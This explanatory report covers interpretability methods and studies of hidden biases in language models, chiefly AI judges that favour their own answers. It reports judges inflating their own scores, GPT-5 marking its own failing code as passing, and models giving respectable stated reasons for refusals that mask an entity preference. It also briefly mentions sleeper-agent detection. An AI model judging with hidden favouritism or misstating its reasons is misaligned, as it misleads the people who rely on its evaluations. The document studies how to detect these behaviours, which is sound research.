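# What interpretability can verify about hidden preferences and biases in language models

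## Hidden preferences, and what it would take to verify one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies and researchers now use these models to make decisions, such as which of two answers is better, which job applicant should get an interview, or where a donation should go. People who rely on those decisions want to know whether irrelevant factors influence them. The usual test is to vary the inputs and count how often each decision results. Researchers hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network between input and output, can also find a preference that the model's answers do not reveal, remove it, and confirm that it is gone.

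News summaries provide a simple case. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had two models, Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each summarise 1,000 news articles. Llama then served as a judge (a language model that scores or compares answers) and chose the better summary of each article. Three models from other companies voted on the same pairs. In some pairs, the outside judges preferred GPT-3.5's summary and Llama chose its own. Suppose Llama had explained that the summary it chose was more concise and kept the key facts. Nothing in that explanation would look wrong. A reader would need the outside votes to suspect anything, and even then a single disagreement would prove little, since impartial judges disagree too.

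Llama-3.1-8B is old now, but newer judges show the same pattern. In the medical evaluation *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did, by an average of 1.22 places.

In this report, a model is biased if something that should not affect its decisions systematically does. When a model judges summaries, its verdict should depend on their quality and not on who wrote them, so a model that picks its own summary because it is the better one is not biased. A hidden preference is a consistent leaning that a model acts on but does not state in its answers or written reasoning. Biases and hidden preferences overlap, but a model could state a bias openly, and a hidden preference could be harmless.

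A model's stated reasons are limited evidence of why it made a choice. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose between two people requesting a resource, such as a PhD candidate and a tenured professor. The output format put the decision before the analysis, so the models wrote their justifications after choosing, and the study reports these texts as stated reasons, not as explanations of the behaviour. Stated reasons do sometimes identify the source of a bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and Aji that models prefer eloquent but less accurate answers and defend the choice by praising the style.

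### Preferences on paper and in conduct

Researchers can easily get a language model to express preferences. They ask it which of two outcomes is better, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a score to each outcome so that the higher score predicts the choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did this with seven models and outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences are coherent. Preferences elicited this way can also be ugly. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a similar exercise in which models rated people from sub-Saharan African countries as much more valuable than people from Western European ones, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians.

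A ranking like that describes how a model answers ranking questions. It counts as a behavioral bias only if it also changes what the model does when nobody asks for a ranking.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested for this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured how five frontier models ranked 72 entities that could benefit from donations, and two independent methods gave highly consistent results. They then gave the models other tasks, without instructing them to act on the ranking.

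Simulated users, whose priorities only sometimes matched the model's ranking, asked where to donate. All five models gave advice that closely followed their rankings, favouring the entities they ranked higher. They also refused more often when the request concerned an entity they ranked low. This behaviour is a bias if the user's priorities should decide the advice.

The results for question answering were quite different. The researchers framed yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark as benefiting one entity or another. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity stood to gain, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. One of the models with an effect went from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence. They found no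 effect on agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools such as a web search. But they used only ten entities and five runs per task there, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

The refusals on the yes/no questions contain something closer to a hidden preference. Slama and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave for refusing. In some cases, a model gave a respectable reason, such as a rule against cheating, but the pattern of its refusals indicated that the entity was probably the real reason.

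So the same ranking can show up strongly in one task and barely or not at all in the next, and anyone verifying a bias has to look at the task they care about. Slama and colleagues also acknowledge that their study is correlational. The rankings predict the advice, but something else in the models could be producing both. They suggest testing for cause with steering vectors, which requires access to a model's internals because researchers add these patterns of numbers to its internal activity to change its behaviour.

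### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists, called activations, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current lists and adds it to them, so the list at any layer equals the original list plus all the updates so far. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for every possible next token, and a judge's verdict is whichever of "A" or "B" scores higher.

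A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers, $w$. Multiplying each entry of an activation $h$ by the matching entry of $w$ and adding the products measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Much interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions. For example, there might be a politeness direction, with activations for polite text lying further along it than activations for rude text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

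A probe finds a direction in a model's activations from labelled examples. To build one for authorship, a researcher records the judge's activations on many pairs of summaries, labels each recording by which summary the judge wrote, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on new pairs, the activations contain information about authorship. Fitting and testing the probe requires only the recordings and their labels, not the judge's verdicts.

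Changing activations is a different kind of experiment. The researcher stops the computation partway, edits the list, lets the remaining layers run, and sees whether the verdict changes. One edit adds a multiple of a direction. Another, known as patching, swaps in activations from a different input. A third deletes whatever lies along the direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

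After that edit, the activation has no component along $w$, so the probe that supplied $w$ can no longer read the property from it. Researchers call this concept erasure when the aim is to make a property unreadable. Reading and changing activations both require white-box access, which is access to the model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

The difference matters because a model can carry information that it never uses. Suppose a judge's final activations hold just two numbers, $q$ and $s$. The first, $q$, is how much better summary A is than summary B, and it is negative when B is better. The second, $s$, is +1 if the judge wrote A and −1 if it wrote B. A fair judge chooses A whenever $q > 0$, and a biased judge chooses A whenever $q + 2s > 0$.

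| Pair | Quality lead of A ($q$) | Judge wrote | Fair judge chooses | Biased judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | A | A | A |
| 2 | −1 | A | B | A |
| 3 | +1 | B | A | B |
| 4 | −3 | B | B | B |

The biased judge always picks its own summary, which is the better one in pairs 1 and 4 but the worse one in pairs 2 and 3. A probe for authorship scores 100% on both judges because both carry $s$, so even careful probing can't tell them apart. Setting $s$ to zero leaves the fair judge's choices unchanged, but the biased judge switches to the better summary in pairs 2 and 3 and keeps its correct choices in pairs 1 and 4.

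Real models do this too. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials that the model got wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an extreme hypothetical case, in which a model always outputs the same class even though one of its own scores determines the correct class exactly. A probe would then be right on every trial that the model gets wrong. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Patching some activations changed the count, even though probes could read little about the count from them.

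### Four claims and their tests

"The model has a bias inside it" can therefore mean several things. In rising order of strength:

1. **Encoded**: the information is present in the activations.
2. **Used**: the information drives decisions.
3. **Specific**: editing it changes only the biased decisions.
4. **Complete**: no other route carries the bias.

To show that authorship is encoded, a researcher needs a probe and some controls. A flexible enough classifier can score well by memorising quirks of its examples, so Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels as well and measuring the gap between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity. If a probe reaches 95% on real labels and 93% on random ones, it has mostly shown that it can memorise, whereas 60% on random labels would show that it had found something more. A probe for authorship may also be detecting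 length if the judge's summaries happen to run longer than its rival's. Random labels will not expose that, so the researcher has to match the summaries on length and test again.

Detecting information inside a model is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, in which simple probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. Removing a bias also requires evidence that the model uses the information, because deleting information it ignores won't fix the bias.

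To test whether a model uses a suspected direction, researchers edit the activations along it and see whether decisions change. A large enough edit in any direction will change some decisions by disrupting the computation, so they must also try edits of the same size in random directions, and the suspected direction has to do clearly better. Barez and colleagues ask for the same comparison in their proposed standards for causal evidence, and they complain that many interpretability papers leave out such baselines. They also distinguish whether a component is necessary, meaning that disabling it degrades the behaviour, from whether it is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when only that component is left working normally.

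In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on a probe for truth. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to label factual statements incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, to split the probe's direction into features. They then ranked the features twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features near the top of both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

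When the researchers picked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% for the overlap against 8.5% for the probe-only features. The overlap still had the larger effect, but the probe-only features clearly had one too. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the edit did not improve the model's accuracy.

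Specificity therefore needs its own test, which is to check the decisions that were already right. Suppose an engineer working on the invented biased judge replaces $s$ with $-2s$ instead of setting it to zero. The rule becomes $q - 4s > 0$. Pairs 2 and 3 now come out right, but pairs 1 and 4 come out wrong, because the judge now rejects its own summary whatever its quality. An engineer who counted only the pairs that used to be biased would report complete success. Barzdukas and colleagues saw this happen with Llama, where some of their edits reversed nearly all of the model's unjustified choices of its own summary, along with most of the justified ones.

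Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the size of an edit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. The usefulness of this measure depends on the controls. For a model judging its own summary against a rival's, the obvious controls are cases where its own summary really was better and cases where it had already chosen the rival's.

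Completeness is the hardest of the four. Suppose the invented judge also uses a third number, $t$, that always equals $s$ but comes from a different source, perhaps from the style of the text where $s$ comes from a label. The rule is now $q + 2s + 2t > 0$, and erasing $s$ leaves all four choices unchanged. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the judge does not use authorship. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour after erasure does not show that the information was unused, because a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved it.

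The researcher therefore has to look for other routes after the edit. This means training a fresh probe to see whether the property is still readable, trying a more flexible probe in case the remaining trace is nonlinear, repeating this at other layers, and running the judge on new material to see whether the old behaviour comes back. Iterative nullspace projection, a standard procedure, automates part of this by repeatedly fitting a probe and deleting its direction, but it removes only what a linear classifier can find.

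### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One sound experiment can establish that a bias exists. If swapping the authorship labels changes a judge's verdicts far more often than chance would, the judge is biased, and later findings about other inputs won't change that. A claim that the judge has no bias covers every input it might receive and every path through the network, but researchers only ever examine some of them.

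A null result from any of the tests above is also ambiguous. A probe may fail because the property is missing or because the probe is too simple to detect it. An edit may change nothing because the model does not use the edited information or because it has a second copy. A behavioural test may find no difference because there is none or because it included too few trials, as may have happened with the agentic tasks in the Security Institute's study.

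Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs for which looking inside a model is most needed, since behavioural tests can only confirm presence. But they also explain why current methods cannot do that job. Explanations of a model's internal mechanisms are often incomplete. The circuits that researchers identify, meaning the sets of connected components they hold responsible for a behaviour, typically account for 60–80% of the variation in it. Many methods also study a simplified stand-in for the model, which can reproduce the model's outputs by different means, so a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still be at work in the original.

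They worry most that a partial inspection will give a team false confidence it would not have had without looking inside the model. In one of their examples, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit is in the other 70%. In another, a team inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing, and calls the model safer, even though features with harmless-sounding descriptions contribute to the deception.

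They recommend that researchers state how much they examined and with which tools, word their claims to match, and run behavioural tests alongside. A report on the news-summary judge could then say that, after the edit, no linear probe at the layers tested could recover authorship. It could also say that, on a stated number of new articles, the judge agreed with the outside judges as often when its own summary was better as when the rival's was. It should add that nobody has yet checked anything other than news. These findings would not support the broader claim that the judge no longer favours itself.

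## Measuring whether AI judges favour their own answers

To find self-preference inside a judge, an engineer first needs to know which of its votes were biased. A natural method is to look for a direction in the activations that separates cases where the judge chose its own worse answer from cases where it didn't. But if the judge was mostly guessing in the first group, the direction will track how hard the questions were, and editing it won't make the judge any fairer.

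Self-preference in AI judges is difficult to measure. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that one simple control removes most of the self-preference that earlier studies reported. Other recent studies have found judges that heavily favour their own answers, sometimes on questions where correctness can be checked. These findings can both be right because "self-preference" covers several effects and each experiment isolates a different one.

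### From win rates to unearned votes

In pairwise judging, a judge $J$ sees a question $x$ and two answers, and replies "A" or "B". Researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each letter. They then repeat the question with the answers swapped and average the two results, because the order can sway the vote. Let $s_J(x, o_J, o_R)$ be the resulting probability that the judge votes for its own answer $o_J$ over a rival's answer $o_R$. The average over all questions is the raw self-preference score:

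$$\text{SP} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[s_J(x, o_J, o_R)\right]$$

A high score proves little, since a strong model that judges itself against a weak one should vote for itself nearly every time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for this by comparing the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the true quality of the answers. Roytburg and colleagues write the same idea with an indicator $G$, which is 1 if the judge's answer really is better and 0 if it is worse:

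$$\text{Acc} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[G(x, o_J, o_R)\right], \qquad \text{Bias} = \text{SP} - \text{Acc}$$

For maths, code and multiple-choice questions, $G$ comes from an answer key or from running the program. For open-ended questions, it comes from a majority vote of three outside models, whose votes agree only moderately well, so $G$ is only an estimate of the true quality of those answers.

This version of bias is also flawed, because two opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 60 out of 100 questions. The judge gives its answer an average probability of 80% on those 60 questions and 30% on the other 40. Its raw score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which equals its true win rate. Its measured bias is therefore zero, even though it underrated its answer on the 60 questions it won and overrated it on the 40 it lost.

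Roytburg and colleagues therefore split the votes by who deserved to win. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average probability the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the same average when its answer is better:

$$\text{ILSP} = \mathbb{E}\left[s_J \mid G = 0\right], \qquad \text{LSP} = \mathbb{E}\left[s_J \mid G = 1\right]$$

$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{Acc}) \cdot \text{ILSP} \; - \; \text{Acc} \cdot (1 - \text{LSP})$$

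The first term is credit the judge did not deserve, and the second is merit it failed to recognise. Both equal 0.12 in the example. ILSP is the relevant measure of favouritism, and several earlier studies used it, treating any sizeable value as bias.

A judge can have a large ILSP even without favouring its own answers. ILSP counts only the questions that the judge got wrong or answered worse than its rival, and a model that couldn't answer a question will often struggle to grade it. An impartial judge that can't tell which answer is right would give each one 50%, so its ILSP would be 50%.

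### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

To separate favouritism from confusion, Roytburg and colleagues ask how the same judge treats an equally bad answer that it did not write. They call this control the evaluator quality baseline, and it works as follows:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's answer lost to the rival's.
2. For each one, find another model $K$ whose answer also lost to that same rival answer.
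3. Ask the judge to compare its own losing answer with the rival's, and record the probability it gives its own.
4. Put $K$'s losing answer in place of the judge's, ask again, and record the probability the judge gives to $K$'s. If several models qualify, average over them.
5. Subtract the second probability, $p_K$, from the first, $p_J$:

$$\text{Surplus}(x) = p_J(x) - p_K(x)$$

Only this surplus counts as bias. The researchers average it over all the questions and use a paired t-test to check whether it is reliably above zero.

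On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-8B rated its own wrong answers lower than other models' wrong answers. It gave its own an average of 33.5% of the vote, and the surplus of −7.6 points implies that it gave the others about 41%. Without this comparison, the 33.5% would look like substantial favouritism.

Gemma-2-9B behaved differently on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. It gave its own losing answers 43.5% and the substitutes about 21%, a gap of 22.9 points. Confusion can't explain that gap by itself, because the questions and the rival answers were the same in both conditions.

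The control also changes which judges look worst. Six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model judged AlpacaEval answers against the same rival, Llama-3.1-70B. The third column below is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Vote share for its own losing answers | Vote share for other models' losing answers | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
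| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The largest model is much better than the smallest at rejecting bad answers, but it is about twice as likely to accept a bad answer when the answer is its own. The smallest model's judgements are close to random whoever wrote the answer. The old measure still ranks the smallest model as the most biased and the largest as the least, so an engineer who used it to pick a model to study would have picked one with essentially no preference for its own answers.

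Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, judge uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The 89.6% figure averages the percentage reduction for each judge on each dataset. A reduction can exceed 100%, as it did for Llama on QuALITY, so judges with no detectable bias pull the average up. Gemma on AlpacaEval kept more than half of its original figure, and Llama-3.3-70B still had a surplus of 23.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Because many judges had no bias that the test could detect and some had a lot, the average doesn't mean that every judge had a tenth of the bias people thought it had.

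### What the surplus could still be

A judge that answered "C" when it took the test will probably still favour "C" when it grades the test, whoever gave that answer. If the substitute answer was "D", the basic control doesn't rule out that the judge prefers its own answer because of the letter rather than the author.

Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only the substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over benchmarks in maths, coding and general knowledge, eight of the eleven judges had a negative surplus. The other three were all large models, with surpluses of 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. Something in the wording or reasoning, beyond the final answer, must have mattered to those three.

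The matching is also loose, because both answers have to lose to the rival, but one may lose narrowly and the other badly. This makes the negative results hard to interpret. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries 49.2% and ended up with a surplus of −17.8 points. This doesn't establish that GPT-4 is biased against itself, because the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

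The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising clinicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank from the judge that wrote it:

$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

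Here $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, where 1 is best. If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, $D$ is +2. Because all the judges rank the same text, writing a good answer does not in itself raise a model's $D$. The average of 1.22 places reported earlier is an average of $D$, which was positive even for judges whose own answers ranked among the weakest.

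This design can't rule out that a judge favours its own answers because of their style. Suppose a model's training rewarded long, cautious answers. The model will write such answers and may also rank them highly, whichever model wrote them. Judges that prefer other styles will rank them lower, so $D$ will be positive even though authorship plays no part. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether the preferred style makes answers better. If caution does improve a medical answer, the outside judges are wrong to rank it lower.

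### Tests with a right answer

One way to limit the role of taste is to have judges apply only criteria that a computer program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges one such yes/no criterion at a time. Some criteria came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, where the judge decides whether code passes a particular test.

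They look only at criteria that an output truly fails, and count how often the judge marks them as passed. Call this share $O(J, M)$ for judge $J$ and author $M$. Their measure divides the judge's share for its own outputs by its average share for the set $S$ of models from other families:

$$\text{Ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J, J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{M \in S} O(J, M)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is lenient with everyone still gets 1.

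On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, at about 20. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and it marked 128 of those (38%) as passed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a judge's high overall accuracy does not rule out favouring its own answers. Qwen3-235B, at the other end, had a ratio of 0.83 and showed no sign of favouring itself. On IFEval, most ratios were only slightly above 1 and few were statistically clear.

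Some of the factor of 20 probably reflects bugs that are hard for any judge to spot. GPT-5 may write better code, which would make its remaining bugs subtler. When five models from different companies, only one of them GPT-5, voted on the same tests, the majority was still about four times as likely to mark a failed test as passed if GPT-5 had written the program.

Pombal and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they sorted programs into difficulty bands by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in most bands. Second, they kept only the tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. When the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, that left 209 tests, and GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude's. The sample is small, and the plausible range is about 3 to 13, but even a ratio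 of 3 is a large effect.

This is close to the control that Roytburg and colleagues use, and it has the same gap, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 missed a special case when writing the code, it may well miss the same case when checking it, which would be a blind spot and wouldn't require favouritism.

GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failed answers from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as those from unrelated models. A preference for its own work wouldn't directly explain this, but blind spots or a style shared by related models would. The cause hardly matters when choosing a judge, because the scores are wrong either way. It matters a great deal when looking inside the model, because there may be no signal there that marks an answer as the model's own. The model may just be making the same mistake when it judges as when it answers.

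Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria include matters of opinion such as tone. Since no program can check tone, they used a majority vote of five models as the reference. After they corrected for how generous each judge was overall, GPT-5 inflated its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, which could easily change the order of the top models on a leaderboard. The two Llama judges showed no such bias.

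### Telling the judge what is its own

All the experiments so far use text that the judge wrote, so they don't separate authorship from style, familiar reasoning and shared mistakes. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates them by having models select text instead of writing it. Ten models were each given the same 200 sentences, which none of them had written, describing story elements such as a character or an event. Each model picked the 20 it thought would make the best story, and the models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

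Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. They also dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero, compared with 0.18 points when those two judges were included. In a second analysis, the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. They found no significant self-preference overall but large differences between judges, so individual judges may still favour their own selections.

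Next, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and made half of the labels false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5. The true source made no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

The experiment shows that a label alone can bias a judge, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards the judge's own writing, because it included no writing. In the medical study, however, revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places, possibly because the judges saw model names rather than the words "your own", and a model may not be able to identify its own name.

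In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones at least 90% of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, the figure was close to 50%, the rate expected from a model with no preference.

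The website, unlike the programming interface, adds hidden instructions that begin with a line identifying the model as ChatGPT. When the researchers added that line, GPT-4o again favoured GPT over Gemini, on 94% of the words. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. Models even favoured a made-up model called Kingo when told they were Kingo.

Because a bias in word games might not matter much, Lehr and colleagues also asked for advice on realistic decisions. In one scenario, a hospital was considering a medical chatbot, and the model rated its safety on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o's instructions identified it as ChatGPT, it rated the chatbot 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When they identified it as Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. Changing the stated identity raised the Gemini chatbot's rating by half a point, which is a bias because the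 model's identity is irrelevant to the chatbot's safety. Across all the scenarios, a rating of the option linked to the model's assigned identity was higher than a rating of the alternative about 66% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

The researchers then told the models to be "neutral and unbiased", which barely helped. In the word task, GPT-4o's preference for GPT fell from 94% to 84%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for its own name stayed at 99%. In the six decision scenarios that the researchers repeated, the models favoured the linked option 64.9% of the time, down from 66.1%, and only one scenario showed a statistically clear reduction. The most visible change was that GPT-4o sometimes refused to do the word task.

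Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were not just playing a part, since a model playing a part should have switched to that of a neutral adviser. That seems too strong, because the instructions still assigned an identity and the word task still required a name after every word, so a model could have tried to follow both the assigned identity and the request for neutrality. Their better evidence is that both models matched words like "I" and "me" with positive words even when they had been given no identity. But people write about themselves that way too, and a model could pick up the habit from ordinary text. These were also 2025 models, and newer ones may follow a request for neutrality more closely.

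This effect differs from the one Roytburg and colleagues measured. Lehr and colleagues' models never judged their own answers. They responded to a name in their instructions, just as Chae and colleagues' judges responded to a label. A direction that separates "You are ChatGPT" from "You are Gemini" in a model's activations might explain those results without affecting how the model chooses between two unlabelled summaries. Without a name or label, a judge could favour a summary for being its own only if it could recognise it from the text.

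## Whether judges favour text because they recognise it

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) introduced the idea that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a human. They asked each model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

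The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models did so more than 90% of the time. Their preference for their own summaries also rose roughly linearly with recognition, although the training included nothing about quality.

The apparent cause and effect could come from the prompts' shared format. Both showed two summaries and asked for "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to give the number of its own summary might keep doing so when the question changes. To check for side effects of training, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or always answering "1". These copies fell on the same line, which the researchers took as support for their hypothesis. But a copy that always answers "1" has to score 50% on both questions once the order is swapped,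 and a copy trained to pick the longer summary might pick it whatever the question.

They also didn't separate deserved votes from undeserved ones. Roytburg and colleagues later applied their control to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same two news collections and found no surplus self-preference in any of the four cases, though the substitute summaries may have been better.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved that recognition causes the preference. They thought a proof would require interpretability tools that did not yet exist, and they suggested paraphrasing the text as another test. Other researchers have since tried both approaches.

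### A direction for "I wrote this"

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) first tested whether the model could recognise its own writing. When shown one text and asked whether it had written it, the model was right 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the kind of text. The base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, did no better than guessing.

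The chat model did much better on pairs of texts, partly because its own texts were often longer. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from a human's but mostly lost the ability to tell it from another model's. This is a problem for the recognition hypothesis, because judges usually compare answers from two models.

To find a direction for authorship, the researchers:

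1. Collected pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had confidently attributed to the right author.
2. Asked about each text again with answer options such as "A) Someone else" and "B) Me", varying which letter meant "me", and kept the 290 pairs where the model was right about both texts.
3. Averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other: $v = \bar{h}_{\text{self}} - \bar{h}_{\text{human}}$.
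4. Removed from $v$ whatever lay along the directions for simply answering "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and "I" or "He".

Adding $v$ to the activations near the middle of the network made the model claim authorship of any text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. At the best settings, this worked every time. For example, the unedited model guessed that a journalist had written a news passage about election lawsuits, but with $v$ added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

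A strong push along a direction can produce behaviour by a route the model would never otherwise use, so deleting the direction is a better test of whether the model uses it. Deleting $v$ at layer 16 cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30% and left answers to unrelated questions unchanged. The model therefore uses $v$ when someone asks who wrote a text. But the claims fell whether or not the model had written the text, so $v$ may have more to do with answering "me" than with identifying the author.

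Ackerman and Panickssery also edited only the activations of the text, not those of the answer. Adding $v$ to one of two texts could make the model choose that text as its own. Deleting $v$ from the texts had a much smaller effect, lowering the model's confidence in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect, so the model must have had other cues. The texts that scored highest along $v$ were cheerful and conversational, while the lowest-scoring ones were unpleasant or technical, so part of what $v$ measures may just be how much a text sounds like a chat assistant.

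They never asked the model which text was better, so their experiments concern recognition and not preference.

### What an authorship probe detects

A probe can find far more information about authorship than the model reveals when asked. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two. They ran each model's summaries, and the human-written ones, back through that model and recorded the activations at one layer. Since summaries differ in length, they averaged over the $n$ tokens:

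$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

They then fitted a linear classifier to 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored a randomly chosen summary by the model above a randomly chosen human one 99.2% of the time, even without the article. When Ackerman and Panickssery asked a closely related Llama to recognise its own writing, it often did little better than chance.

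The probe might have been detecting something other than authorship, so the researchers ran several controls. A probe trained only on technology news worked almost as well on business, entertainment and world news, which rules out topic as the explanation. The same result rules out the possibility that the probe had memorised its training examples, which is the main problem a test with random labels checks for. The researchers also put all the text in lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

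As a control, Ardoin and colleagues took the probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's own summaries and tested it on summaries by Ministral-3-8B, a model from Mistral. The probe separated Ministral's summaries from human ones with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for Llama's own. A probe for Llama's authorship should have grouped Ministral's summaries with the human ones, so this probe mostly detects machine-written text.

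Ministral's own probe was more specific, with its accuracy falling from 99.9% on Ministral's summaries to between 77% and 81% on those of the three Llama models. The researchers conclude that the traces models leave are partly shared and partly specific to each model. That is reasonable for Ministral, but the Llama result gives little sign of a specific trace. To study a judge that compares its own answers with another model's, a researcher would need to train the probe to tell the two apart, using answers matched on quality and style.

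### Judges that know, or claim to know, the author

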